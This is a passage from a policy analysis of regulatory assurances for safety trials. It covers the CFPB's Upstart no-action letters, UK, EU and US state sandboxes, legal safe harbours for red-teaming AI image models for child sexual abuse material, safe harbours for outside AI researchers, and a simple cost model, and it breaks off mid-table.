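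The CFPB adopted its first no-action policy in 2016. It planned to grant letters only rarely and expected one to three requests a year. Bankers' associations thought that estimate might be too high, the ABA Banking Journal (2016) reports. Upstart received the first letter in September 2017. In it, CFPB staff said only that they had "no present intent to recommend" action under the Act, as the CFPB explained at the time. The law firm Manatt noted that only Upstart could rely on the letter, which would expire after three years.

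The second letter was much stronger. In November 2020 the CFPB (2020) itself promised that for 36 months it "will not make supervisory findings or bring a supervisory or enforcement action" over alleged discrimination by the model. The promise covered examiners' findings as well as penalties, so on this point it was firmer than anything bank supervisors said about pilots in 2018. The CFPB also told Upstart that it could reasonably rely on the promise.

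In return, Upstart had to test the model regularly for adverse effects on particular groups and for accuracy within each group, and send the CFPB the results. It had to look for less discriminatory models that would still meet its business needs, compare its model's effect on access to credit with that of other models, and give the CFPB access to the code it used for this work. It also had to notify the CFPB of significant changes to the model before making them.

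In August 2019 the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter* reported promising early results from a comparison of Upstart's model with a traditional one. According to Upstart's summary, its model approved 27 percent more applicants, and average interest rates on approved loans were 16 percent lower. Reg Report's *Bureau asserts use of ‘alternative data’ by one firm reaped benefits* (2019) adds that applicants under 25 were 32 percent more likely to be approved, and those earning less than $50,000 were 13 percent more likely. The CFPB said that the results for minority, female and older applicants showed no disparities that required further analysis under the testing plan.

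These figures suggest that the model widened access to credit, but they do not show that the letter was the reason. Upstart might have lent the same way without it, and the CFPB later pointed out that other companies with similar models had no letter.

Around the time Upstart listed its shares in December 2020, several nonprofits objected to its use of educational data. Upstart agreed to independent monitoring by the law firm Relman Colfax, which found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how to judge whether the model complied with the Act, and the monitor ended the arrangement.

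The monitor's finding and the CFPB's 2019 statement can both be true. The CFPB's test compared the new model with a traditional one, and a model can be no worse than its predecessor while still approving Black applicants less often than white ones. Such a disparity does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because a lender may be able to justify it by a business need if no less discriminatory model would serve that need as well. But what a firm reports depends on what the agency asks it to measure, so a firm can report honestly on every test in its letter and still not address the question its critics care about most.

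### Why the letter ended

On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The CFPB wanted time to study them, but Upstart did not want to wait. It asked the CFPB to shorten the letter's term from 36 months to 18, so that the letter would expire on 30 May. The CFPB treated this as a request to terminate the letter and terminated it on 8 June.

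According to Banking Dive, the order attributed Upstart's request to "time-sensitive model changes" that the company could not make if the CFPB reviewed them properly. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), an article on a legal blog, quotes the CFPB as agreeing that its review would have prevented "quick business decisions". Upstart updates its model often, and it apparently preferred giving up a protection that few other lenders had to accepting a few months' delay.

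The terms made this conflict likely. They required Upstart to give notice of a significant change but not to get permission. However, the promise covered only the model described in Upstart's application. If Upstart had given notice and gone ahead, it could not have been sure that the letter still covered the new version. The CFPB could not responsibly extend its promise to a model it had not examined. A trial of a new safety technique would raise the same difficulty, since the firm would want to fix problems found in the early results.

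The CFPB also said in the order, nearly five years after the first letter, that it had not endorsed the model or done the analysis needed to tell whether the model broke the law. A no-action letter does not require that analysis, but the public could easily mistake one for approval. The CFPB later complained that outside observers had made this mistake and that Upstart had become a market leader after receiving the letter. In 2021, Upstart's bank partners made 1.3 million loans through the platform, worth $11.8 billion.

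Politics probably played a part too. The CFPB granted the second letter under the first Trump administration and ended it under Biden, a month after calling the no-action programme ineffective. Upstart could see the agency losing interest in the arrangement. Still, even a friendlier CFPB would have needed time to study the new variables.

### The CFPB's policy now

The CFPB let the 2019 policy behind the second letter expire on 30 September 2022. *CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies* (2022), from the community bank trade association ICBA, reports that the agency thought the policy had failed to encourage innovation that helped consumers and had not been transparent enough.

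The replacement policy of January 2025 responded directly to the Upstart case. The CFPB would no longer give a letter to a single firm, and would invite the applicant's competitors to apply for the same protection. Recipients could not advertise their letters. Each letter would last two years, and would lapse automatically if the firm materially changed its product without first getting an amendment. These conditions would have made a letter harder to mistake for an endorsement, but less useful for a trial, because a firm would have had to reveal its new idea to rivals and get permission for each material change.

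There was little time to find out, because the CFPB withdrew the policy on 12 May 2025, after another change of leadership, along with more than 60 other documents. In the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency said it wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on firms. It gave no separate reason for dropping no-action letters, which are meant to reduce that burden. It also argued that firms had no strong claim to rely on guidance, because they understood that guidance generally does not bind anyone.

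The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* listed no replacement in April 2026. The agency could still write a letter, since its discretion over enforcement never depended on the policy, but firms have no published procedure for requesting one. The tracker does list as active a 2020 bulletin on firms that examine themselves, then report and fix the problems they find. A lender that discovers a problem during a trial can therefore report it and hope for leniency, but it will not know before the trial starts whether the agency will grant it.

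## What protection does a sandbox give a firm that tests under supervision?

A firm with a no-action letter runs its trial alone and reports to the agency. In a sandbox, the regulator agrees the test plan with the firm, monitors the test and can stop it. This contact eases the problem that ended Upstart's letter, because officials who already know the system can judge a change to it more quickly. But the regulator also sees whatever the trial reveals, so the invented bank would want to read the terms closely before applying.

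Sandbox terms vary widely. Some regulators lift a rule for the length of the test, while others offer advice and some leniency. None of the schemes below was designed mainly for safety techniques, though a firm could use most of them to test one.

| Scheme | Penalties lifted | For how long | Who decides | Designed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial regulator's sandbox | Its own disciplinary action, if it issues a letter or waives a rule | The test | The regulator | Financial products, and technology that helps firms comply |
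| UK AI Live Testing | None automatically | The firm's time in the programme | The same regulator | AI that firms are ready to use with customers |
| UK data protection regulator's sandbox | None for certain, but action is "unlikely" if the firm meets five conditions | The agreed plan | The regulator | New uses of personal data |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Fines under the Act, and sometimes under other laws | A limited time set in the plan | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | New AI systems before launch |
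| Utah | Whatever the agreement lists, such as reduced fines | 12 months, with one extension | A state AI office and the relevant agencies | AI products |
| Texas | Punitive action by the state under waived laws | Up to 36 months, or longer for good cause | A state technology department and the relevant agencies | AI products |
| SANDBOX Act (a bill) | Civil and criminal enforcement of waived federal rules | Two years, with up to four renewals | Federal agencies, with an appeal to the White House | AI products and business methods |

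### The UK's Financial Conduct Authority

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, has run a sandbox since 2016. The sandbox accepts firms of any size, including technology companies that help regulated firms meet their obligations, so a bank or a company selling monitoring software could apply. Tests are typically short and involve a limited number of consumers. A firm must agree a testing plan with the FCA before it enters.

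The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, a guide for applicants, describes several tools. The weakest is an informal steer, which a firm follows at its own risk because senior managers may never have considered it. Individual guidance is more formal and explains how the FCA would interpret its rules for that test. The FCA can also waive or modify its own rules if they are "overly difficult" for the test, but it cannot waive national or international law.

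Where neither guidance nor a waiver is suitable, the FCA can issue a no-enforcement-action letter. The letter rules out only disciplinary action by the FCA, applies only during the test, and does not limit what the firm owes to consumers.

This would give limited help to a British bank that did the same parallel run as the invented bank. The duty to report suspected money laundering comes from an Act of Parliament, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, so the FCA could not waive it. A letter could stop the FCA from disciplining the bank over a gap during the test, but presumably not over earlier missed reports. The letter would end with the test, so the bank would also want to know whether the FCA could use the results afterwards.

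In 2025 the FCA added AI Live Testing, for firms that have a working AI prototype and want to use it in live markets. It consulted in April, received 67 responses and began working with the first firms in October. Its summary of the responses, *FS25/5* (2025), describes tailored support from the FCA's regulatory and technical teams. The FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each, and the second could start testing in April 2026. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* (2025) notes that the scheme is voluntary and that firms compete for places.

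Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* names NatWest, Monzo and Santander in the first cohort. Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI* lists uses such as debt resolution, financial advice and complaints handling, which are customer products. The tests do examine how firms evaluate and monitor these products, so a firm may well improve its safety methods along the way.

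Finadium's *Firms think UK FCA's AI Live Testing could help overcome "PoC paralysis"* reports that firms responding to the consultation wanted the FCA to keep AI Live Testing separate from its supervision of them. This is understandable, because a bank that shows a technical team where its model fails would not want to discuss the same failure with its supervisor later. The request also suggests that firms did not think joining the programme would in itself protect them.

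In late 2025 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, publicly promised that the authority would not pursue firms every time their AI went wrong and would concentrate on egregious failures that firms did not deal with. This promise covers far more firms than any sandbox could, and it directly addresses the fear that a trial will fail. But it is only a statement of attitude, and firms and the FCA may disagree about what is egregious. It is also less clear how the promise applies when the AI works well and reveals weaknesses in the firm's older controls.

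### Comfort from the data protection regulator

A better detector often needs more personal data, or data from several firms, which involves the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's sandbox has accepted methods for detecting crime. According to the ICO, the technology company FutureFlow brought a platform that lets several financial institutions pool transaction data after replacing the details that identify customers. The ICO says a group of banks also entered to explore whether they could lawfully share information about risky customers. The Home Office and UK Finance, the banks' trade association, helped to run that pilot.

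In its entry letter to participants, the ICO includes a passage headed "Comfort from enforcement". If a firm inadvertently breaks data protection law while developing or testing its idea, the ICO will first talk to the firm to establish the facts. It expects that enforcement would be unlikely to be appropriate if the firm:

- tried to identify the risks and reduce them
- reports actual or potential breaches immediately
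- has acted on the ICO's advice during the sandbox
- stops the data processing concerned
- deals with the ICO's concerns promptly and satisfactorily.

These conditions reward a firm for reporting problems, and a safety trial needs those reports. But the firm must stop the processing that caused the breach, so the comfort protects the firm but not necessarily the trial. The ICO also keeps all its enforcement powers and warns that it is more likely to use them if a firm has withheld relevant information.

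The ICO's comfort covers only data protection law, so it would not stop the FCA or a prosecutor from acting if the banks' shared information revealed missed reports. A firm may also have to compensate people for losses that a test causes.

The firm must have an approved plan for closing the test down at any point without harming the people whose data it uses. Either the firm or the ICO can leave on two weeks' written notice, and the ICO can end the arrangement immediately for a serious breach that the firm cannot or does not repair. The ICO can also suspend or end a test that has unexpected consequences.

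The ICO has also offered firms a "statement of regulatory comfort" when they leave the sandbox. In an older guide, the ICO said it would, where possible, state that it had seen no indication that the product would break data protection law. The statement covered only the product as it stood in the sandbox, and the ICO could revoke it if it learned something new or if the law or market changed. A firm that retrains its model after leaving therefore has the same difficulty as Upstart. Participants need written consent to tell outsiders that they are in the sandbox, which makes it harder to advertise participation as official approval.

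ICO's *Latest news* records a new participant as recently as February 2026, but the regulator wants stronger tools. In January the ICO (2026) had funding to design a scheme that would temporarily release firms from specific requirements. By July it had concluded that the scheme was feasible but needed an Act of Parliament, according to MLex's *Sandbox to test AI uses is only feasible with new legislation* (2026). According to UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* (2026), the aim is to let firms test ideas that would otherwise violate data protection requirements.

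The government wants similar powers across the economy. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), published in July, distinguishes an advisory sandbox, which offers guidance within existing rules, from one that temporarily changes or suspends the rules. The government planned to seek powers for the second kind in a Regulating for Growth Bill. One use would be an AI Growth Lab, in which several regulators oversee the same test. In March a Liberal Democrat peer, Earl Russell, asked whether the lab would ever be able to modify safety obligations. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that it would have built-in safeguards (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

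### The EU AI Act

The EU has gone further than either UK regulator by putting a safe harbour from fines into legislation. Article 57 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets a firm develop and test an AI system under supervision for a limited time before launch. Under the amended text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the authorities "shall" impose no administrative fines for infringements of the Act if the firm keeps to the agreed plan and terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

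Article 57 also partly addresses the problem of several regulators, which FinCEN never solved. If another authority, such as a data protection regulator, actively supervised the test and gave guidance on complying with its own law, it cannot fine the firm under that law either. An authority that took no part in the test can still fine the firm.

Suppose a company uses a sandbox to test a new way of detecting bias in software it is developing to rank job applicants. The test shows that the software unfairly rejects older applicants. If the company has followed the plan and guidance, it faces no fine under the Act. It still has to reduce the problem, and the authority can suspend or stop the test if no effective remedy is possible. The company also remains liable to third parties, so an applicant who suffers damage from the experiment can claim compensation.

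The company's position is weaker if it already sells an earlier version of the software. Article 57 covers testing before launch, and its sentence on fines refers only to "prospective providers", although its sentence on liability also includes current providers. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) describes the protection as covering violations during the sandbox period. The company therefore probably could not rely on this protection if the new test also revealed bias in the version it sold last year.

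The AI Act's requirements still apply during a sandbox test. Genicot (2025) points out that the Act does not explicitly allow exemptions and instead gives firms flexibility by limiting sanctions. A claimant may still be able to use a breach in court even if it did not lead to a fine. A firm can leave the sandbox with written proof of what it did and a report on the results. The authorities must take these documents "positively into account" when they later assess the product. US banks cannot currently count on as much credit for a good trial.

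The Act's aims for sandboxes include legal certainty, innovation, learning by regulators and faster access to the market. Supervisors must help firms to identify risks and test remedies, so a firm could bring a safety technique to a sandbox, but only as part of an AI system it is developing.

Member states originally had to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. This amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It also postponed many requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Nobody can fine a firm for breaching a requirement that doesn't yet apply, so the promise of no fines protects firms less now than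 it will in two years.

The amendments also allow the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act, to open an EU-wide sandbox. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes that smaller companies would get priority. The sandbox would cover, among others, AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as an AI lab's chatbot. It is less clear how the sandbox would affect the separate duties on the underlying models.

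The Commission consulted on common rules for national sandboxes in December 2025 but had not adopted them by April 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Without such rules, one country's authority might approve a plan that another would refuse, and firms could choose the most lenient authority. In September the Commission also proposed a non-binding recommendation to member states on sandboxes in general, though Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

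### Utah, Texas and the SANDBOX Act

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 lets a state office negotiate a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with each company. The agreement limits the test, for example by the number of users, and sets out the relief, which may include lower fines, time to fix a violation before any fine, and terms on when the company must compensate users. Under the 2024 Act, an agreement lasts up to 12 months and the office can extend it once by the same period. The scheme was running in September 2026, when *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) described officials using the tests to study what new rules the state might need.

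Giving a firm time to fix violations suits a safety trial quite well, because the firm can avoid a fine by repairing a problem but gains nothing by ignoring it. If the agency only promised not to act, the firm would have less reason to fix problems quickly.

Texas offers broader relief. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without certain state licences or approvals. The Department of Information Resources runs the programme and must agree each test with the relevant agencies. The attorney general and state agencies cannot punish a participant for breaching a waived law during the test. They cannot waive the Act's own bans, such as the ban on AI systems designed to encourage self-harm. Neither Texas nor Utah can waive federal law, so neither could help the invented bank with its suspicious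 activity reports.

The SANDBOX Act, which the Republican senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would cover federal rules. A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would pass the application to the agencies responsible for the rules. Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), each agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If an agency did not answer in time, the White House office could presume that the agency had no objection. A company could appeal a refusal to the same office, which could overrule the agency.

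A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. While the waiver lasted, a company that kept to its written agreement could not face civil or criminal enforcement under the waived rule. Consumers could still sue for actual damages. The company would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and would normally have 30 days to correct a breach of the agreement before it could lose the waiver.

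For the invented bank, this protection would be stronger than anything FinCEN has offered. The 30-day deadline for suspicious activity reports is set by regulation, so the bank could ask for more time to work through its 450 extra alerts. If the deadline were waived, prosecutors could not enforce it. The bank could also ask for relief from the 2011 guidance on validating models, because the bill covers guidance. But a waiver would start only once the bank had signed an agreement, so it would not cover the previous year's missed reports.

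The bill's purposes are product development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation. Applicants would have to reduce safety risks, but agencies would not have to favour a trial that aims to make AI safer. A company could use the same procedure to test a better safeguard or to drop an expensive one.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects to automatic waivers and to the White House's power to override agencies. Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. Cruz replies that a sandbox "is not a free pass", according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, notes that the bill could not waive federal statutes, state laws or consumers' rights to sue. But many federal safety requirements exist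 only as agency rules, and one could be waived because an understaffed agency missed a deadline.

The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview*. The CLARITY Act, a bill on digital assets, includes a separate proposal for "AI Innovation Labs" in financial regulation. In September, consumer and civil rights groups urged Senate leaders to reject that proposal, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026).

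## What happens when the safety test itself would break the law?

A regulator's promise does not change the law. Such a promise is enough for most safety trials because they are legal in themselves. It is not enough for tests involving child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because British and American law forbid almost everyone to make or keep such images, whatever the reason. A firm that wants to run such tests needs protection in statute.

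### How a test becomes an offence

A developer normally checks a safeguard by trying to break it, which the industry calls red teaming. Testers send an image model thousands of requests, including some that use offenders' tricks, and see what gets through. The testers do nothing illegal unless the safeguards fail. The model then produces an illegal image, which the testers have made and now possess, so the developer risks prosecution only when the test finds a weakness.

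The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, says in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". For example, a developer can check separately whether a model produces sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, but can only guess whether the model could combine the two. According to the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), developers also can't verify that a fix has worked.

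AISI describes the material as illegal "in all contexts", which is slightly too strong. The Protection of Children Act 1978 has a defence for someone who needed to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. But the accused has to prove this in court after being charged, and few employees would want to risk a trial in which the jury might not accept that routine product testing was necessary.

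Building a detector raises a similar problem. Software that looks for known images needs only their digital fingerprints, which a company can hold safely, but software that recognises new images usually has to learn from examples that somebody must hold legally. Measuring how many images the detector misses takes another set of examples. In the United States, the REPORT Act of 2024 lets online services keep reported material for longer than a year if the purpose is to reduce child exploitation. This helps a large platform that already finds and reports such images more than it helps a new company with nothing to report.

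The UK is also creating an offence that could cover a more demanding kind of test. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning a program or service made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years, and managers who consent to the offence are personally liable. A government factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), assures developers that the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. But anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so a careful developer would want to know how easily an offender could turn its model into a generator. The direct way to test this is to adapt a copy, which the section forbids. This section too has a defence for preventing crime, but again the developer would have to prove it. The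 offence had not taken effect by late July 2026.

### The UK's testing defence

The government announced a solution on 12 November 2025. Its press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), said ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities as authorised testers. It named the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds such images online and gets them removed. The IWF had acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but more of them were in the most severe category.

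Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the testing provisions took effect on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act passed, but they only give ministers the power to create defences. Before a developer can rely on one, the Home Office has to write regulations, both Houses of Parliament have to approve them, and the Secretary of State has to authorise that developer. Until then, a developer that runs the test has no more protection than it had in 2025.

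The Act also leaves most of the conditions to the regulations, but it allows ministers to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees, and make breaching a condition a crime punishable by a fine. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. It is working with the Home Office to consult industry, child safety groups, police and academics on safeguards that would stop images from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing.

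A firm that breaks the terms of a no-action letter only loses its protection. An authorised tester that breaks a condition could lose its defence to the original offence and also be fined for the breach. The Home Office justifies this by the sensitivity of the material, which seems reasonable, but a developer worried about making an honest mistake may prefer to keep using indirect methods.

The defence can cover a fairly broad range of crimes, including making abuse images of children, possessing an image-generator for producing them, possessing extreme pornography, and creating or sharing intimate images of adults without consent. It can also cover possessing written guidance on abusing children, so a developer could get authorisation to test a chatbot as well as an image model. Ministers can add further offences by regulation.

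It covers a narrower range of activities. The Act defines testing as finding out whether a technology has been made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. Training a detector on illegal images does not obviously fit this definition, unless the detector forms part of such a test. The UK may therefore have legalised testing an image model for its ability to produce this material, but not developing a tool to detect what it produces.

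Suppose an authorised AI lab sends 10,000 requests to its image model and 30 of them produce illegal images. If the lab has kept to its conditions, it has a defence for all 30. It then improves the safeguards, runs the same requests again and gets two illegal images. That is far better evidence of improvement than any indirect method could give. But the defence covers only what the testers did. If the weaker version was already on sale, the lab may still be liable for images that customers made before the fix, as with the bank's look-back problem.

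Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, objected that the lab would not have to run the test. She called the measure "permission, not obligation" (Westminster Brief, *Crime and Policing Bill*). Her amendment would have made risk assessment mandatory and required companies to mitigate the risk within 14 days. The Lords rejected it by 145 votes to 121 on 2 March 2026 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). Her objection has some force, because a developer that prefers not to know can choose not to apply. But Parliament could hardly have required direct tests before anyone had worked out how to run them safely. AISI and Thorn, a child safety organisation, have published a voluntary protocol that covers how developers should act on what they find.

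A single UK minister will authorise testers for England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, whereas FinCEN never found a way to speak for every authority that might act against a bank. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* records the UK government's reasons, which a committee there had requested. The government said that separate powers could lead to different criteria and safeguards, and leave testers unsure of the law. It also refused to make the regulations depend on Scottish ministers' consent, because that could slow the scheme down. The committee pointed out that the two parliaments could have achieved the same consistency by passing coordinated rules, and that the Scottish Parliament would have no formal scrutiny of the regulations.

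However, the authorisation applies only in the UK. Most of the largest AI labs are American, and a British defence would not protect staff in California who open the same images.

### The United States

American federal law bans knowingly producing or possessing an image that is indistinguishable from one of a real child in a sexual act, or that has been altered to show an identifiable child in one. A separate statute covers obscene images of children who do not exist. Neither law has an exception for safety research. A person who possesses fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police. This is of little use to a lab whose test produced 30 images, and it applies only to possessing images, not to producing them.

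Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford University, reported with Grossman and Liu in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) that legal risk was holding back red teaming at mainstream AI companies. Pfefferkorn has called on Congress to create a safe harbour for such testing. Prosecutors might well never charge a lab that was plainly trying to protect children, but the lab would have to ask its employees to rely on that. A promise from the Justice Department would not bind the states, most of which have their own laws against such images.

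US constitutional law complicates matters but doesn't help the labs much. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on purely virtual images, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images, ruling that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material at home. The judge let charges of producing and distributing them go ahead, and the government appealed. The ruling gives a lab very little to rely on, because a company's test takes place in an office and involves producing images. British law doesn't protect even private possession at home, and *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines this difference for forensic investigators.

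In 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a narrower measure, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would encourage developers to screen their training data for abuse images and give those that do some protection from liability. Screening would remove one source of the problem, but it would not show whether the finished model could still produce such images, because a model can combine things it learned separately. The SANDBOX Act would not help either, since it could lift agency rules but not criminal statutes.

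### The EU's temporary permission to scan

In Europe, privacy law was the obstacle to detection. Many email and messaging services had for years voluntarily scanned users' messages for abuse images. On 21 December 2020, a change in EU telecommunications law brought these services under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, and the scanning lost its clear legal basis. Facebook switched off much of its scanning in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and some others continued. Over the following months, reports about EU users to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, fell by more than half.

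The EU responded in July 2021 with a temporary exemption, Regulation 2021/1232. It allowed, but did not require, services to look for known abuse images, new ones and adults grooming children. It did not allow them to scan audio calls. The technology had to intrude on privacy as little as possible, and before introducing a new method, a service had to assess its effect on privacy and consult the data protection authority. Human reviewers had to confirm suspected new images and grooming before the service reported them to the police.

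Each service also had to publish a yearly report on how much data it had processed, how many cases it had found and how often its technology made errors. This was a sensible condition, because it would help the EU learn from the exemption whether scanning worked. But the companies counted different things in different ways. When the European Commission reviewed the exemption in December 2023, it concluded that the data were insufficient for a definitive answer on whether the scanning was proportionate. That main question remained open after two years of compulsory reporting, largely because nobody had made the companies use the same measures from the beginning.

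The exemption was meant to last only until August 2024, by which time the EU expected to have a permanent law. Governments and the European Parliament could not agree on that law, mainly because of disputes over compulsory scanning and encrypted messages, so they extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by two more years. The Parliament and the governments appear not to have agreed in time, so the exemption lapsed.

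A service that had complied with every condition then faced the same choice as in December 2020. It could stop using a working detector and expect reports to fall, or continue and risk breaking privacy law. Lawmakers can restore a permission later, but it does not cover the scanning done in between unless they make it retroactive. An approaching expiry date also discourages companies from improving their detectors, because they have little reason to spend two years building one that they may have to switch off as soon as it is ready.

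Still, privacy advocates had good reasons to want an end date. The exemption allowed companies to read the private messages of people who weren't suspected of anything, and a deadline forced lawmakers to look at it again. But it was probably a mistake to let the exemption expire whether or not lawmakers had decided what should replace it.

The UK is relying on a duty instead. Rules that the regulator Ofcom finalised in November 2026 would require large platforms to detect abuse images, including previously unseen ones, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. A platform under this duty does not depend on a permission that could expire, but the duty covers only content users share publicly, so it avoids the hardest part of the European dispute.

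### Outside researchers

Outside researchers who test an AI lab's models face a different mix of obstacles. Most of their tests involve no serious crime, but the tests may break the lab's terms of service, which often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and the lab can close the researchers' accounts or sue. Researchers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and section 1201 of US copyright law, which bans circumventing digital locks.

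*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies for two voluntary commitments, and more than 350 people signed an open letter in support. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also stop suspending their accounts, for example by letting an independent body approve researchers in advance or by offering a fair appeal. The second commitment matters because a company can end a project by closing an account, without going to court. The image company Midjourney, for instance, had banned an artist who showed that its model reproduced scenes from films.

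A company can make both promises without new legislation, but it can only give up its own claims, so it cannot stop a film studio from suing or a prosecutor from bringing charges. It also has to decide who counts as a researcher, since people who want to misuse a model will claim to be testing it.

The Justice Department had already dealt with part of the criminal risk. Under a policy of May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw and designed to avoid harm. Researchers cannot enforce the policy in court, and it binds neither the states nor companies that sue under the same Act. How much AI research the policy covers is also unclear. A researcher who tricks a model into revealing another user's data has found a security flaw in the ordinary sense, but one who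 shows that a model gives worse medical advice to women may not have.

Supporters of AI research tried to close this gap in copyright law by asking for a new exemption from section 1201, which bans circumventing digital locks. The US Copyright Office recommends exemptions every three years, and one already covers security research. The new one would have covered tests for bias and other harmful behaviour in AI. In October 2024 the Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office found that the researchers' problems came mostly from account suspensions and terms of service, not from section 1201. That finding supports Longpre and colleagues' view that companies can provide much of the remedy.

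The companies have partly met this request. In August 2024 Anthropic offered selected researchers payment to attack its safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI ran similar programmes for attempts to extract dangerous biological information. These programmes give participants clear permission, but the company chooses the participants and the questions. A researcher studying something the company would rather leave alone still has to rely on its general terms. Longpre and colleagues renewed their request in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) and asked for disclosure programmes that cover a much wider range of flaws.

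In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Because the wording is standard, researchers don't have to compare each company's terms. The safe harbour also covers unwanted behaviour that is not a security flaw. However, it applies only to companies that adopt it, and no company can authorise a researcher to make an illegal image.

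## In theory, when does an assurance raise safety and when does it lower it?

An assurance can change whether a firm tries a new method and how much it spends on maintaining the old one. Regulators aim to influence the first decision, but a loosely worded assurance can also affect the second. The firm could then neglect its existing safeguard while running a promising trial.

### A model with two decisions

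Suppose a firm expects a benefit B from a trial that costs c to run. The trial may also expose something for which an authority penalises the firm. If the chance of this is p and the penalty is F, the expected penalty is p times F. A firm that cares only about money runs the trial if

B > c + pF

Suppose a trial would bring a firm $3 million in benefits (B) and cost $1 million to run (c), with a 0.2 probability (p) of a $15 million penalty (F). The expected penalty is $3 million, so the total expected cost is $4 million, which exceeds the benefit, and the firm declines. If an assurance cuts p to 0.05, the expected penalty falls to $0.75 million and the total to $1.75 million, so the firm goes ahead.

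The firm changes its mind when p falls below about 0.13. A vague promise that cuts p only to 0.15 leaves the total at $3.25 million, so the firm still declines. The decision depends on the firm's own estimate of p, which includes penalties from every authority that might act. A regulator's private intention to be lenient therefore has no effect until firms believe it.

The same firm also spends $2 million to maintain its baseline control, because neglecting it would bring a 30 percent chance of the $15 million penalty, or $4.5 million on average. Suppose the authority promises general leniency to any firm that runs a trial, and the chance of a penalty for neglect falls to 10 percent. Neglect then costs $1.5 million on average, which is less than the maintenance, so the firm drops the control.

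| Promise | Cost of trial plus expected penalty | Does the firm run the trial, worth $3 million to it? | Expected penalty for neglecting the control | Does the firm pay $2 million to maintain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | No | $4.5 million | Yes |
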